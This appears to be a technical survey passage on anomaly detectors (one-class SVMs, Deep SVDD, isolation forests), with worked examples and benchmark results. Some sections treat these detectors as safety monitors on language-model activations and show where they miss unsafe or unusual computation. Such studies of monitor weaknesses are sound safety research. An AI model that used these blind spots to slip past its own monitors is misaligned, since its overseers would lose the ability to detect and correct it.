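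Useful kernel widths lie between two extremes. With a very narrow kernel, all reference points are dissimilar to each other and get nearly equal weights. The one closest to an input then dominates the sum, so the detector ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest neighbour. With a very wide kernel, $k(z_i,z)$ is close to $1-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2$, and the detector ranks inputs by their distance from a single central point in the original feature space.

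### Two reference points and two kernel widths

With a single feature and reference points at 0 and 2, each point has a weight of one half by symmetry. For $\nu$ below 1, both points lie on the boundary, so $\rho=\frac{1}{2}(1+k(0,2))$.

With a kernel of width 2 ($\gamma=0.25$), $k(0,2)$ is 0.37 and the offset $\rho$ is 0.68. A test point at 1 has a similarity of 0.78 to each reference point, so its weighted sum is also 0.78. This exceeds $\rho$, so the detector accepts the point. With a width of 0.5 ($\gamma=4$), $\rho$ is 0.50 and the sum at 1 is only 0.02, so the detector flags the same point.

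| Test point | Score with width 2 | Score with width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The wide kernel treats everything from 0 to 2 as normal. The narrow kernel accepts almost nothing except the reference points and flags even a test point at 0.1. Two reference points are not enough to determine which boundary is right, because the gap between them could be normal or anomalous.

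The narrow kernel also gives nearly the same score to the points at 3 and 10. A Gaussian kernel is close to zero a few widths away from the data, so scores level off at $\rho$, whereas nearest-neighbour distance keeps growing.

For any two reference points on their own, the detector accepts the midpoint if they are less than about 1.56 kernel widths apart.

### Clusters of different spread

Anomaly detectors generally assume that most normal data lie in a limited region, even if the space around it is unlimited. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. A bell curve satisfies it because 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, although its tails never end. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel also assumes that one kernel width suits the whole boundary.

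That assumption fails when some normal groups are tight and others loose. Suppose the points at 0 and 2 belong to two tight classes with nothing normal between them. A third, looser class has reference points at 20 and 23, and its normal images can fall anywhere between them. Let $\nu$ be small enough that no reference point falls outside the boundary. The pairs are too far apart to affect each other at moderate widths, so the midpoint rule applies to each separately. Accepting a normal image at 21.5 requires a width of at least 1.9, and flagging an anomaly at 1 requires a width below 1.3, so no width does both.

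A large $\nu$ can also make an outlier near a dense group look more normal than a normal point in a loose group. In the earlier example for the local outlier factor, the dense group runs from 0 to 1 and the loose group from 10 to 20. At $\nu=1$ and a width of 1, the similarities add up to 5.9 for the outlier at 1.3 but only 1.8 for the normal point at 15.5, because the outlier has more reference points nearby.

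Classifiers tend to produce features that form many clusters. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, plotted the penultimate features of a CIFAR-10 network in two dimensions and found ten small clusters, one per class. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, describe compact features as desirable for one-class detectors, meaning that images of the same class should have similar features. A single detector for the whole network has to treat all ten CIFAR-10 classes as one class, even if each is compact on its own.

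The kernel value also depends on the number of features. In the earlier example with 512 features, squared distances average 1,024, so a typical kernel value is 0.36 with $\gamma=0.001$. With $\gamma=1$, it is $e^{-1024}$, which a computer normally rounds to zero, and no reference point then has any similarity to another.

Researchers usually choose $\gamma$ using validation data that include some anomalies, but such data may not be available for a deployed detector. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead made artificial outliers by shifting normal examples at the edge of the data, and tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 1. This method needs no real anomalies, but the chosen $\gamma$ depends on how closely the artificial ones resemble them.

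### An early layer or a late one

Abdelzad and colleagues addressed the problem of many clusters by using features from a layer before the penultimate one. They reasoned that the last layers learn to separate the classes, whereas in an earlier layer all the normal images may still form a single cluster, apart from the anomalies.

To find such a layer, they fitted a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel and $\nu=0.001$ to the training activations at each layer. One-class SVMs work better with fewer features, so in convolutional layers they averaged the absolute activations of each channel over all positions in the image. They measured how well each detector separated the network's own test images from one OOD dataset, and kept the layer with the lowest error.

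The chosen layer was the second convolutional layer for a small digit classifier and for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and the first pooling layer for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100. For a 44-layer residual network, it was the thirteenth residual layer with CIFAR-10 and the ninth with CIFAR-100. Four OOD datasets led to the same choice for the CIFAR-10 residual network, so Abdelzad and colleagues concluded that the dataset used for the selection hardly matters.

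On that network, the one-class SVM had an AUROC between 98.3% and 99.1% on four sets of real images. The Mahalanobis distance reached about 73% on three of them, but Abdelzad and colleagues computed it at the last layer before the class probabilities. Both the detector and the layer differed, so the gap does not show that the SVM itself is better.

Wang and colleagues came to a different conclusion about layers. They attached a one-class SVM to each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and mixed five OOD datasets: indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN), varied objects (Tiny ImageNet), house numbers, textures, and single-colour images. AUROC varied greatly between layers.

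| Network trained on | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.2 | 89.6 | 66.0 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 83.7 | 72.4 | 37.8 | 73.5 | 85.3 |

Performance reaches a peak at layer 3 and falls in the middle of the network. With CIFAR-10, it then rises to a higher peak at the end. With CIFAR-100, AUROC is worse than chance at layer 12 but almost 36 points higher at layer 13.

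These averages also depend on the mix of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the fifth layer was best for detecting house numbers and the last layer was best for LSUN scenes. The detectors at early layers responded mainly to colour and texture, and those at late layers to objects and scenes. This matches Ruff and colleagues' distinction between low-level anomalies, such as a flaw in a fabric, and semantic ones. Three of the five datasets look much simpler than ordinary photographs, so the averages favour the early layers.

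Wang and colleagues also retested the method of choosing one layer, using another dataset of scenes, iSUN, for the selection. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, the selected layer had an AUROC of 86% on textures but only 52% on LSUN, close to chance. They attribute such failures to differences in complexity between the test images and the dataset used for selection, but this does not explain the LSUN result, since they regard LSUN and iSUN as similar in complexity.

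Part of the early layers' advantage in the 2019 results may have come from how the images were resized. Benchmarks shrink larger OOD photographs to the size of CIFAR images. Wang and colleagues found that the simple interpolation common in earlier work, including that of Abdelzad and colleagues, leaves jagged artefacts that make the shrunken images easy to detect. Early layers are sensitive to such fine detail. With a better resizing method, the single-layer detector's AUROC for LSUN on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 was 88%, compared with 98% in the original paper, but the two studies also trained separate networks and selected the layer on different datasets.

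Their own solution was to use every layer and take the highest of the 13 scores. They standardised the features at each layer to make the scores roughly comparable, and fine-tuned the network together with the detectors. On average, the combination beat every single layer. However, a normal image can now get a high score by looking unusual at only one layer. On LSUN, the combination's AUROC was lower than that of the retested single-layer method in all three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

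The layer also affects what kind of anomaly a detector could find. At VGG-16's second convolutional layer, the network has only filtered small patches of the image, and most of the computation that leads to a label happens later. A high score at this layer is evidence that the input is novel, but it provides little information about whether the later computation is novel.

### Language-model activations

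Researchers have begun to fit the same detector to language model activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses it as a baseline on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The method standardises activations from one layer and fits a Gaussian-kernel boundary to safe examples only, with $\nu$ and $\gamma$ as adjustable settings.

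Safe text covers many subjects and styles, so its activations may well form clusters of different spread, as an image classifier's do. A width that suits one subject could then be wrong for another, and a safe request on a subject absent from the reference set could look as anomalous as an unsafe one. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that a layer choice tuned on one kind of unsafe text may not work for other kinds.

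## Deep SVDD

A one-class support vector machine works with fixed features. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2018) replaced the fixed kernel with a neural network trained only on normal data. The method, deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), keeps the idea of an enclosing sphere. Training adjusts the network's weights so that normal inputs are mapped close to a fixed centre, and a new input's anomaly score is the squared distance between its network output and that centre.

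### The two objectives

Let $\phi(x;W)$ be the network's output for an input $x$, where $W$ stands for all its weights, and let $c$ be the centre. For $n$ normal training examples, the one-class objective is

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2.$$

The first term is the average squared distance from the centre. The second is weight decay, which sums the squared weights in every layer $\ell$ and so discourages large weights.

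The soft-boundary objective also learns a radius $R$ and lets some training examples fall outside the sphere:

$$\min_{R,\,W}\ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\max\{0,\ \|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2-R^2\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2.$$

As in a one-class SVM, $\nu$ limits the share of training examples that fall outside the sphere. Ruff and colleagues trained the weights for five passes through the data with the radius $R$ fixed, then recomputed $R$, and repeated.

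With trained weights $W^*$, the score is

$$s(x)=\|\phi(x;W^*)-c\|^2.$$

The soft-boundary version subtracts $R^2$, which makes the scores of points outside the sphere positive but leaves the ranking unchanged. The detector stores no reference vectors, so scoring an input takes one pass through the network.

To choose the centre $c$, Ruff and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. They initialised Deep SVDD with the compressing half, ran training data through it once, and fixed $c$ at the average output. Other centres gave similar results in their experiments, but this one made training faster and more robust. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019), however, reports that setting the centre after autoencoder pretraining is crucial to performance.

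### Hypersphere collapse

Both objectives have a useless solution in which the network outputs $c$ for every input. All the distances are then zero, which minimizes the distance term. But anomalies also score zero, so the detector cannot tell them from normal inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse because the radius shrinks to zero.

A network with one input, one weight and no weight decay is enough to see when this can happen. Suppose $\phi(x)=wx$, the centre is 1, and the normal inputs are 2 and 3. The best weight is 5/13, which maps the normal inputs to 0.77 and 1.15, for an average loss of 0.04. An anomaly at 10 lands at 3.85 and scores 8.1. The detector works because no single weight maps both 2 and 3 to exactly 1. Three design choices remove that obstacle:

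- **A trainable centre.** Setting $w=0$ and $c=0$ sends every input to the centre. The same thing happens if someone fixes the centre at 0 in advance, so $c$ must differ from the output that the network gives when all its weights are zero.
- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its weighted inputs. With $\phi(x)=wx+b$, the choice $w=0$, $b=1$ gives zero loss. In a deeper network, a bias in one hidden layer is enough if the later layers can turn the resulting constant into $c$.
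- **Bounded activation functions.** A sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\phi(x)=\text{sigmoid}(5x)$, the normal inputs both land within 0.0001 of the centre, and so does the anomaly at 10. The saturated unit has become a constant, which can serve as a bias for the next layer.

Ruff and colleagues prove the third point for any monotonic activation function with a nonzero upper or lower bound, if some feature has the same sign in every example. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, avoids this problem because its only bound is zero, and a constant zero cannot serve as a bias.

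At least one later paper misreports this rule. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sun and Fan, 2023) states that activation functions "should be bounded" and cites the 2018 paper, which in fact recommends unbounded functions or functions bounded only by zero. The confusion may come from the 2018 paper's summary, which recommends networks "without bias terms or bounded activation functions", where "without" applies to both.

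A network can collapse even if it follows the rules. If some input feature has the same nonzero value in every normal example, a network without biases can use that feature as a bias. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* that the standard model, even with its biases removed, collapsed to a single point at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1.

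### Preventing collapse

Removing the biases also limits what a network can learn, so Chong and colleagues tried two penalties, each added to the Deep SVDD loss, that might let them restore the biases.

One penalty injects noise through random labels. An extra linear layer tries to predict several yes-or-no labels for each image from its features, but the labels are coin flips, redrawn at every training step. The idea is that a classifier with real labels would keep the features spread out across its decision boundary, and that constantly changing labels should spread them in many directions. However, the penalty cannot prevent collapse by raising the loss, because the best prediction for a coin flip is a 50% probability, which a network with constant features can also output. Any protection it gives must come from the noise it adds to the training steps.

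The other penalty applies when the features in a batch of images vary too little:

$$\max\{0,\ d_t-\text{average feature variance in the batch}\}.$$

This penalizes collapse as long as the threshold $d_t$ stays well above zero. Chong and colleagues started it at 0.1 and divided it by 10 every three epochs, so after 15 epochs it was 0.000001. A constant threshold prevented collapse even at high learning rates but could severely hinder feature learning.

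The gains were small on the usual test, which treats one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. AUROC was 67.9% for the standard model, 68.6% with random labels and 67.6% with the variance penalty. Random labels raised AUROC more, from 85.7% to 91.3%, when all ten classes were normal and the anomalies were photographs with coloured strokes drawn on them. Neither penalty prevented collapse at the two higher learning rates. The reported scores for those rates are from the best epoch before the collapse, and choosing that epoch required validation data that included anomalies.

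Other remedies make the network keep more information about its input. *DASVDD* (2021) adds an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss. An autoencoder cannot reconstruct varied images from constant features, so the centre can safely be trained, but the two loss terms are hard to balance. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) addresses the same problem in a different family of models and constrains the features to stay sensitive to changes in the input.

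*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) uses an invertible network, which cannot send two inputs to the same point. Training such a network $f$ to match a standard Gaussian minimises, up to a constant, the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)\|^2-\log|\det J|,$$

where $|\det J|$ is the factor by which the network expands or shrinks volume. The first term is a Deep SVDD loss with its centre at zero. The second grows without limit as the network squeezes the data towards a point. In a uniformly scaling flow, the volume factor is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by distance from the centre also ranks them by estimated density.

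Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, prevent collapse with labelled anomalies. Normal examples should lie within a radius $R$ of the centre, and anomalies should have a squared distance of at least $R^2+\rho^2$. With $d$ for an example's distance from the centre, $m$ normal examples and $q$ anomalies, the objective without weight decay is

$$\min\ R^2-\nu\rho^2+\frac{1}{\nu_1 m}\sum_{\text{normal}}\max\{0,\,d^2-R^2\}+\frac{1}{\nu_2 q}\sum_{\text{anomalies}}\max\{0,\,R^2+\rho^2-d^2\}.$$

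If everything collapses to the centre, each labelled anomaly falls short by $R^2+\rho^2$. The allowed settings have $\nu\nu_2\le 1$, so the penalty for this shortfall at least cancels the reward $\nu\rho^2$, and the total cannot be negative. A network that keeps the normal data at the centre and moves the anomalies out to a squared distance of $\rho^2$ reaches a lower total, $-\nu\rho^2$. Collapse is therefore no longer the best solution, and Yang and colleagues can train the centre and radius as part of the network's last layer.

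Yang and colleagues' method has an AUROC of 83.4% on the CIFAR-10 test, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD, but unlike Deep SVDD it was trained on a random 10% of the anomalous images. These roughly 4,500 images are nearly as many as the 5,000 normal ones, and they come from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. The labels alone may explain much of the gain. When Chong and colleagues gave Deep SVDD labelled anomalies from just one of the nine classes, with a loss that rises as those anomalies approach the centre, its AUROC went from 67.9% to 80.9%.

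### Results on CIFAR-10

Ruff and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test ten times, with a different class as the normal class each time. They trained a small convolutional network on the 5,000 training images of that class and tested it on all 10,000 test images. The shallow detectors received the pixels after principal component analysis had reduced their dimensionality. The table compares the AUROC of the one-class version of Deep SVDD with that of the shallow detectors.

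| Normal class | One-class SVM | Kernel density estimate | Isolation forest | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 61.6 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Automobile | 63.8 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 65.9 |
| Bird | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Cat | 55.9 | 56.4 | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| Deer | 66.0 | 66.2 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| Dog | 62.4 | 62.4 | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| Frog | 74.7 | 74.9 | 42.9 | 67.7 |
| Horse | 62.6 | 62.6 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
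| Ship | 74.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Truck | 75.9 | 76.0 | 58.9 | 73.1 |
| **Average** | **64.8** | **64.9** | **55.5** | **64.8** |

On average, a trained network did no better than a kernel density estimate on compressed pixels. Ruff and colleagues chose the SVM's kernel width using some test images, which gave it a slight advantage, but they did not do this for the density estimate. The shallow methods were clearly ahead on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues suggest that these images have strong overall structure, such as a truck with road below and sky above, which a network built from small local filters may not use well. The soft-boundary version averaged 63.3%. Deep SVDD beat the best shallow detector on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, averaging 94.8% against 92.3%.

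*PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) got better results on CIFAR-10 without training a network on it. It took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and scored each test image by its average distance to the nearest normal images, which gave an AUROC of 92.5%. The comparison is not quite fair to Deep SVDD. ImageNet's labels include many kinds of dogs, ships and trucks, so the pretrained network had already learned to recognise things that serve as anomalies in this test, while Deep SVDD was trained on 5,000 images of a single class.

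Reiss and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained network with the one-class loss and reached 96.2%. They also found that the original Deep SVDD training improved the autoencoder's features no more than whitening, a simple linear rescaling that gives all directions the same spread.

Fine-tuning with this loss can also make good features worse. Chong and colleagues started from a pretrained network too. Their fine-tuned Deep SVDD models scored near 68% on the one-class test, while a one-class SVM on the network's original features scored 75.3%. On the images with coloured strokes, Deep SVDD did better, scoring 85.7% to the SVM's 66.7%.

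### What the loss does not control

Deep SVDD assumes that a network can map normal data close to one point, the centre, while anomalies stay away from it. Training optimises only the first of these, because the loss contains no anomalies. Two networks that fit the normal data equally well therefore have the same loss, even if one maps anomalies far from the centre and the other maps them to it. In the extreme case, full collapse, the network maps every input to the centre. But a network can also keep the normal data slightly spread out and still lose the features that would have revealed a particular anomaly.

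Reiss and colleagues tracked this process during fine-tuning. All the images moved towards the centre, including the anomalies. The normal images moved faster at first, so the anomalies' distance from the centre grew relative to the average for normal training images. Later this relative distance shrank, and AUROC fell with it. The simplest remedy was to stop training early, after 15 epochs on CIFAR-10. Reiss and colleagues also penalised changes to the weights that had mattered most for the original ImageNet task, which delayed the collapse. Much of the separation between normal images and anomalies therefore comes from the features the network had at the start, and training for too long destroys it.

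Xiao and colleagues point out that the first half of the assumption can also fail, because normal data need not fill the sphere. In their example, a network trained on thyroid records left a large part of the sphere empty, and an anomaly that landed there would be classified as normal. Varied normal data make the problem harder. To map all ten CIFAR-10 classes to one point, a network must discard the features that distinguish an airplane from a frog, and some anomalies may differ from normal images in those same features.

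### Raw inputs and frozen activations

When Deep SVDD trains on raw inputs, it learns its own features, so its score does not measure how any other network processes the input. Ruff and colleagues tested it on adversarial examples, which were photographs of stop signs with small alterations chosen to make a classifier mislabel them. Deep SVDD trained on 780 ordinary stop signs and separated 20 altered signs from 270 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 80.3%. The images it ranked as most anomalous also included badly cropped signs and signs seen from odd angles. The detector had no access to the classifier, so an altered sign would get the same score whether or not it fooled the classifier. Fine-tuning a copy of the classifier with Deep SVDD would not fully solve this, because the copy's activations drift away from those of the original as training continues.

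The alternative is to leave the monitored model unchanged, record its activations $z$ at some layer, and train a small Deep SVDD network on them. The score then depends on the model's own processing, but the small network decides which parts of it count. With a single linear layer and no bias, $\phi(z)=Vz$, the one-class objective has an exact solution:

$$V=c\,v^\top,\qquad v=\left(M+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}I\right)^{-1}\mu,$$

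where $\mu$ is the average activation vector, $M$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the normal data, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The score becomes

$$s(z)=\|c\|^2\,(v\cdot z-1)^2.$$

The small network's score depends on one weighted sum of the activations, however many outputs the network has. For example, a layer's 4,096 activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting that sum.

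Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for every normal input, and the second varies between −1 and 1 with an average of zero. Without weight decay, $v=(1,0)$, so the detector keeps the first activation and discards the second. It can catch an unusual computation that changes the first activation. But if the computation leaves the first at 1 and pushes the second to 50, the score is zero, even though the unscaled distance to the nearest normal vector is at least 49.

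The exact solution does not carry over to networks with several nonlinear layers, which can respond to more than one sum. But the loss still falls whenever such a network ignores a feature that varies among normal inputs, and an unusual computation may show up as an extreme value of such a feature. A small network trained on frozen features can collapse too. Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, trained a linear layer to bring each normal image close to its nearest normal neighbours, and found that the loss pushed the layer's weights towards zero. They added a penalty for moving far from the original features and reached an AUROC of 97.0% on CIFAR-10, but the same anomaly score on the original features reached 96.6% with no training.

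*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tested a small Deep SVDD network on activations from six language models, recorded at the last token of each response. The normal data were about 206,000 safe examples from many sources, and the anomalies were harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. Deep SVDD's average AUROC ranged from 39% to 67%, compared with 76% to 91% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations. On three models, Deep SVDD was worse than chance, so unsafe examples tended to land closer to the centre than safe ones. Its results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points. The paper attributes the poor results to compressing all the data into a single representation, when different groups of inputs use different features.

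Deep SVDD did much better in Hofmann, Huber and colleagues' *AP-OOD* (2026). The monitored model summarises BBC news articles, and the anomalies were other news, Reddit posts and chat conversations. On the model's representations of the input text, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 91.6%, compared with 88.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 80.4% for nearest neighbours. It did worst on CNN and Daily Mail articles (75.8%), which were the most similar to the training data. The two studies may differ because articles from one broadcaster are probably much easier to gather around a single point than 206,000 examples of assorted safe text. In both, the anomalies were unusual or unsafe texts, so a high score could reflect what the text was about without any change in how the model processed it.

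## Isolation forests

Nearest-neighbour detectors, one-class SVMs and Deep SVDD all score an input by a distance or a similarity. An isolation forest instead counts the random cuts needed to separate the input from the reference points. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) introduced the method in *Isolation Forest*, reasoning that anomalies are few and different, so it should take fewer cuts to separate them from the other points.

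### The algorithm

A forest typically consists of a few hundred trees. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the reference set, usually 256 vectors. It picks one coordinate at random, then a random cut point between that coordinate's smallest and largest values in the subsample. The cut separates the vectors below it from the rest. The algorithm then cuts each group again with a newly drawn coordinate and cut point, and stops when every vector is alone or has passed through $\log_2 256 = 8$ cuts.

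Suppose there is only one coordinate, with reference points at 0, 1, 2 and 10. The first cut falls uniformly at random between 0 and 10, so it has an 80% chance of landing between 2 and 10 and isolating the point at 10. On average, it takes 1.2 cuts to isolate that point and 2.9 to isolate the point at 1.

A new input follows the same cuts down each tree until it reaches a leaf, a group that the tree does not divide further. Its path length $h$ is the number of cuts on the way. With $E[h]$ for the average over all trees, the anomaly score is

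$$s = 2^{-E[h]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the subsample and $H(n-1)$ is the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}$. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length in a random tree built on $n$ points, so an input with a path of average length scores 0.5.

For $n=256$, $H(255)$ is 6.12 and $c$ is about 10.2. An input with a mean path of 4 scores $2^{-4/10.2}\approx 0.76$, and one with a mean path of 12 scores 0.44. Path lengths can exceed the limit of eight cuts because the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts it skipped. An input that reaches the limit in a leaf with ten reference points has a path length of $8+c(10)$, or about 11.9.

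A forest of 300 trees scores an input with at most 2,400 comparisons, however large the reference set is, whereas comparing an input with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 vectors of 512 features takes about 26 million subtractions. Subsampling also helps when the reference set contains a few unnoticed anomalies that resemble each other. In the full set they would make one another harder to isolate, but a sample of 256 is likely to include few of them.

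### What the method assumes

An isolation forest assumes that a few cuts on single coordinates can separate the anomalies, though it assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the assumption about cuts fails, in which the normal points form a ring around the anomalies. Each coordinate of an anomaly, taken alone, has a value that also occurs in the ring, so horizontal and vertical cuts need about as many steps to isolate the anomalies as to isolate the normal points.

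Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests work well on high-dimensional data with many irrelevant features, and also when the training data contain no anomalies. Network activations usually meet both conditions, since a layer has hundreds or thousands of features and the reference set is meant to be normal. However, there are reasons to doubt that isolation forests work well on activations.

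### One coordinate at a time

Suppose a layer has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly is shifted by 10 standard deviations along a direction that weights every feature equally. Each feature then shifts by only $10/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.44$. About two-thirds of normal values lie further than that from the mean, so a cut on any one feature does very little to isolate the anomaly.

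Taken together, the features give clear evidence. Projecting the data onto the right direction would show the full 10 standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require knowing that direction, rises on average from 512 to 612, an increase of about three times its normal standard deviation of 32.

A large change in a single feature is also hard to detect, because the forest rarely cuts on that feature. An input's paths contain at most 2,400 cuts, so each of the 512 features gets fewer than five on average. Even if five trees isolated the anomaly after one cut instead of ten, the mean path would fall by only 0.15 and the score would rise from 0.500 to 0.505. Irrelevant features are therefore harmless only if the anomaly shows up in a large share of the other features.

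The problem is worse for language models, whose layers often have thousands of activations. If a layer has 4,096, then 2,400 cuts leave at least 1,696 activations with no effect on a given input's score. More trees would cover more activations, but each activation would still account for only a small share of the cuts.

### Scores that depend on the axes

Cutting along single coordinates also makes the score depend on the choice of axes. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) showed this with points from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the origin. Points equally far from the centre should get about the same anomaly score, but the standard forest gave lower scores in bands along the two axes, where a point at (4, 0) passes through many more cuts than one at (3, 3). Vertical cuts concentrate where most of the horizontal values are, but each one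 extends far above and below the data.

The bands are a bigger problem when there are two clusters, one around (10, 0) and the other around (0, 10). The bands from the two clusters cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where the forest gives low scores even though there are no data. An anomaly at the origin shares its horizontal position with one cluster and its vertical position with the other, so the forest is likely to score it as normal.

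Rotating the data by 45 degrees removes the coincidence. The clusters move to about (7, 7) and (7, −7), while the anomaly stays at the origin. The anomaly's first coordinate is now far below that of every normal point, so it is easier to isolate. The distances between points have not changed, so a nearest-neighbour detector would give the same scores as before.

The axes of a network's feature space can be arbitrary too. A classifier's output layer multiplies the penultimate features by a weight matrix. Rotating all the feature vectors and applying the opposite rotation to that matrix leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but an isolation forest on the features produces different scores. Much the same holds for the residual stream of a language model, because the layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices. The original axes may still be useful, because operations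 such as ReLU act on each coordinate separately, which can give individual features a meaning that a rotation would obscure.

### Nothing beyond the reference range

Every cut falls between the smallest and largest reference values in a group, so the forest draws no boundaries outside the data. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, in *Anomaly Detection Forest* (2020), considered an anomaly that exceeds every reference value of some feature. A cut on that feature can separate it from all the reference points except the largest, but only if the cut falls between the two largest reference values. For a group of $m$ values in ascending order, the probability is

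$$\frac{x_m-x_{m-1}}{x_m-x_1}.$$

If the reference values run from 0 to 5 and the second-largest is 4, a uniformly random split separates the largest from the rest with probability one-fifth. The probability is the same for an anomaly at 6 as for one at 600. Both end up in the leaf of the reference point at 5, so the tree cannot distinguish them from it. Scores therefore level off far from the data, as they do for a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

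The algorithm cannot cut a feature that has the same value throughout a group. This matters for ReLU features, which are often zero. If a feature is zero for every reference image and an anomaly raises it to 50, the change has no effect on the score. Even if one reference image in 1,000 activates the feature, about 77% of subsamples of 256 images contain no such image, and the trees built on them never cut that feature.

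Sternby and colleagues argue that isolation forests are less suited to purely normal training data than their inventors suggest. All the leaves that give high scores come from unusual but normal reference points. A new normal input that resembles one of these points also gets a short path and may raise a false alarm. An anomaly is likely to get a high score only if some reference point is extreme in the same way.

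They fix this by adding empty leaves. Once a group is small enough, the algorithm also cuts outside the range of the group's values, and an input beyond such a cut falls into a leaf with no reference points. The tree is more likely to catch anomalies that lie further outside the range. This method outperformed the standard isolation forest on a collection of 14 public datasets. However, the outer cuts normally extend beyond the range by only one standard deviation of the feature, calculated over the whole reference set. If a continuous feature never varies in that set, this margin is zero, so the new method cannot cut on that feature either.

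### Cuts at random angles

The extended isolation forest of Hariri and colleagues replaces cuts on single coordinates with cuts at random angles. For each cut, it draws a random direction $v$ and a random point $p$ within the range of the data, and sends an input $x$ to the left if

$$(x-p)\cdot v\le 0.$$

The low-scoring bands then disappear. In a test with 2,000 training points and 200 added anomalies, AUROC rose from 91.9% to 99.9% for the single cluster and from 86.9% to 99.9% for the pair. On four real datasets with 6 to 36 features, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 6.4 percentage points.

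Some dependence on the axes remains, because $p$ comes from a box aligned with them. In high dimensions, much of that box is far from the data, and a cut through a point there may leave all the data on one side. A later variant, which Xu and colleagues describe, projects the data onto $v$ and picks a cut within the range of the projected values. This avoids cuts that fail to split the data and makes the scores independent of rotation, apart from random variation between forests.

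Oblique cuts can also respond to a feature that is constant in the reference set, because each cut gives some weight to every feature. With 512 features, a change of 50 in one feature typically moves the projection onto a random direction by about 2.2 normal standard deviations.

Random angles do not solve the problem of the anomaly displaced by 10 standard deviations. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the displacement measured along it is typically only about 0.44 standard deviations, whichever way the displacement points.

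*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) changes the distribution of angles so that the forest isolates unusual values of chosen features more quickly. This could reduce the dilution if the relevant features are known before an anomaly occurs, but they often aren't.

### Deep Isolation Forest

Oblique cuts are still flat, so an anomaly inside a ring of normal points remains hard to isolate. Xu and colleagues pass the data through neural networks with random weights and cut the outputs along single coordinates. Because the networks are nonlinear, these flat cuts are curved in the original space, and some may separate the anomaly from the ring.

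Deep Isolation Forest uses 50 untrained networks and builds six trees on the outputs of each, for a total of 300 trees. To run all the networks at once, it derives their weights from a shared matrix, rescaled with small random vectors for each network. This reduced the total fitting time on ten datasets from 951 to 129 seconds.

The method also changes the score. At each cut $k$ on an input's path, it measures how far the relevant network output $z_{j_k}$ lies from the cut point $\eta_k$. The average of these gaps over a path of $K$ cuts is

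$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|z_{j_k}-\eta_k|,$$

and the anomaly score is the usual one multiplied by the average of $g$ over all trees:

$$s = 2^{-E[h]/c(n)}\times E[g].$$

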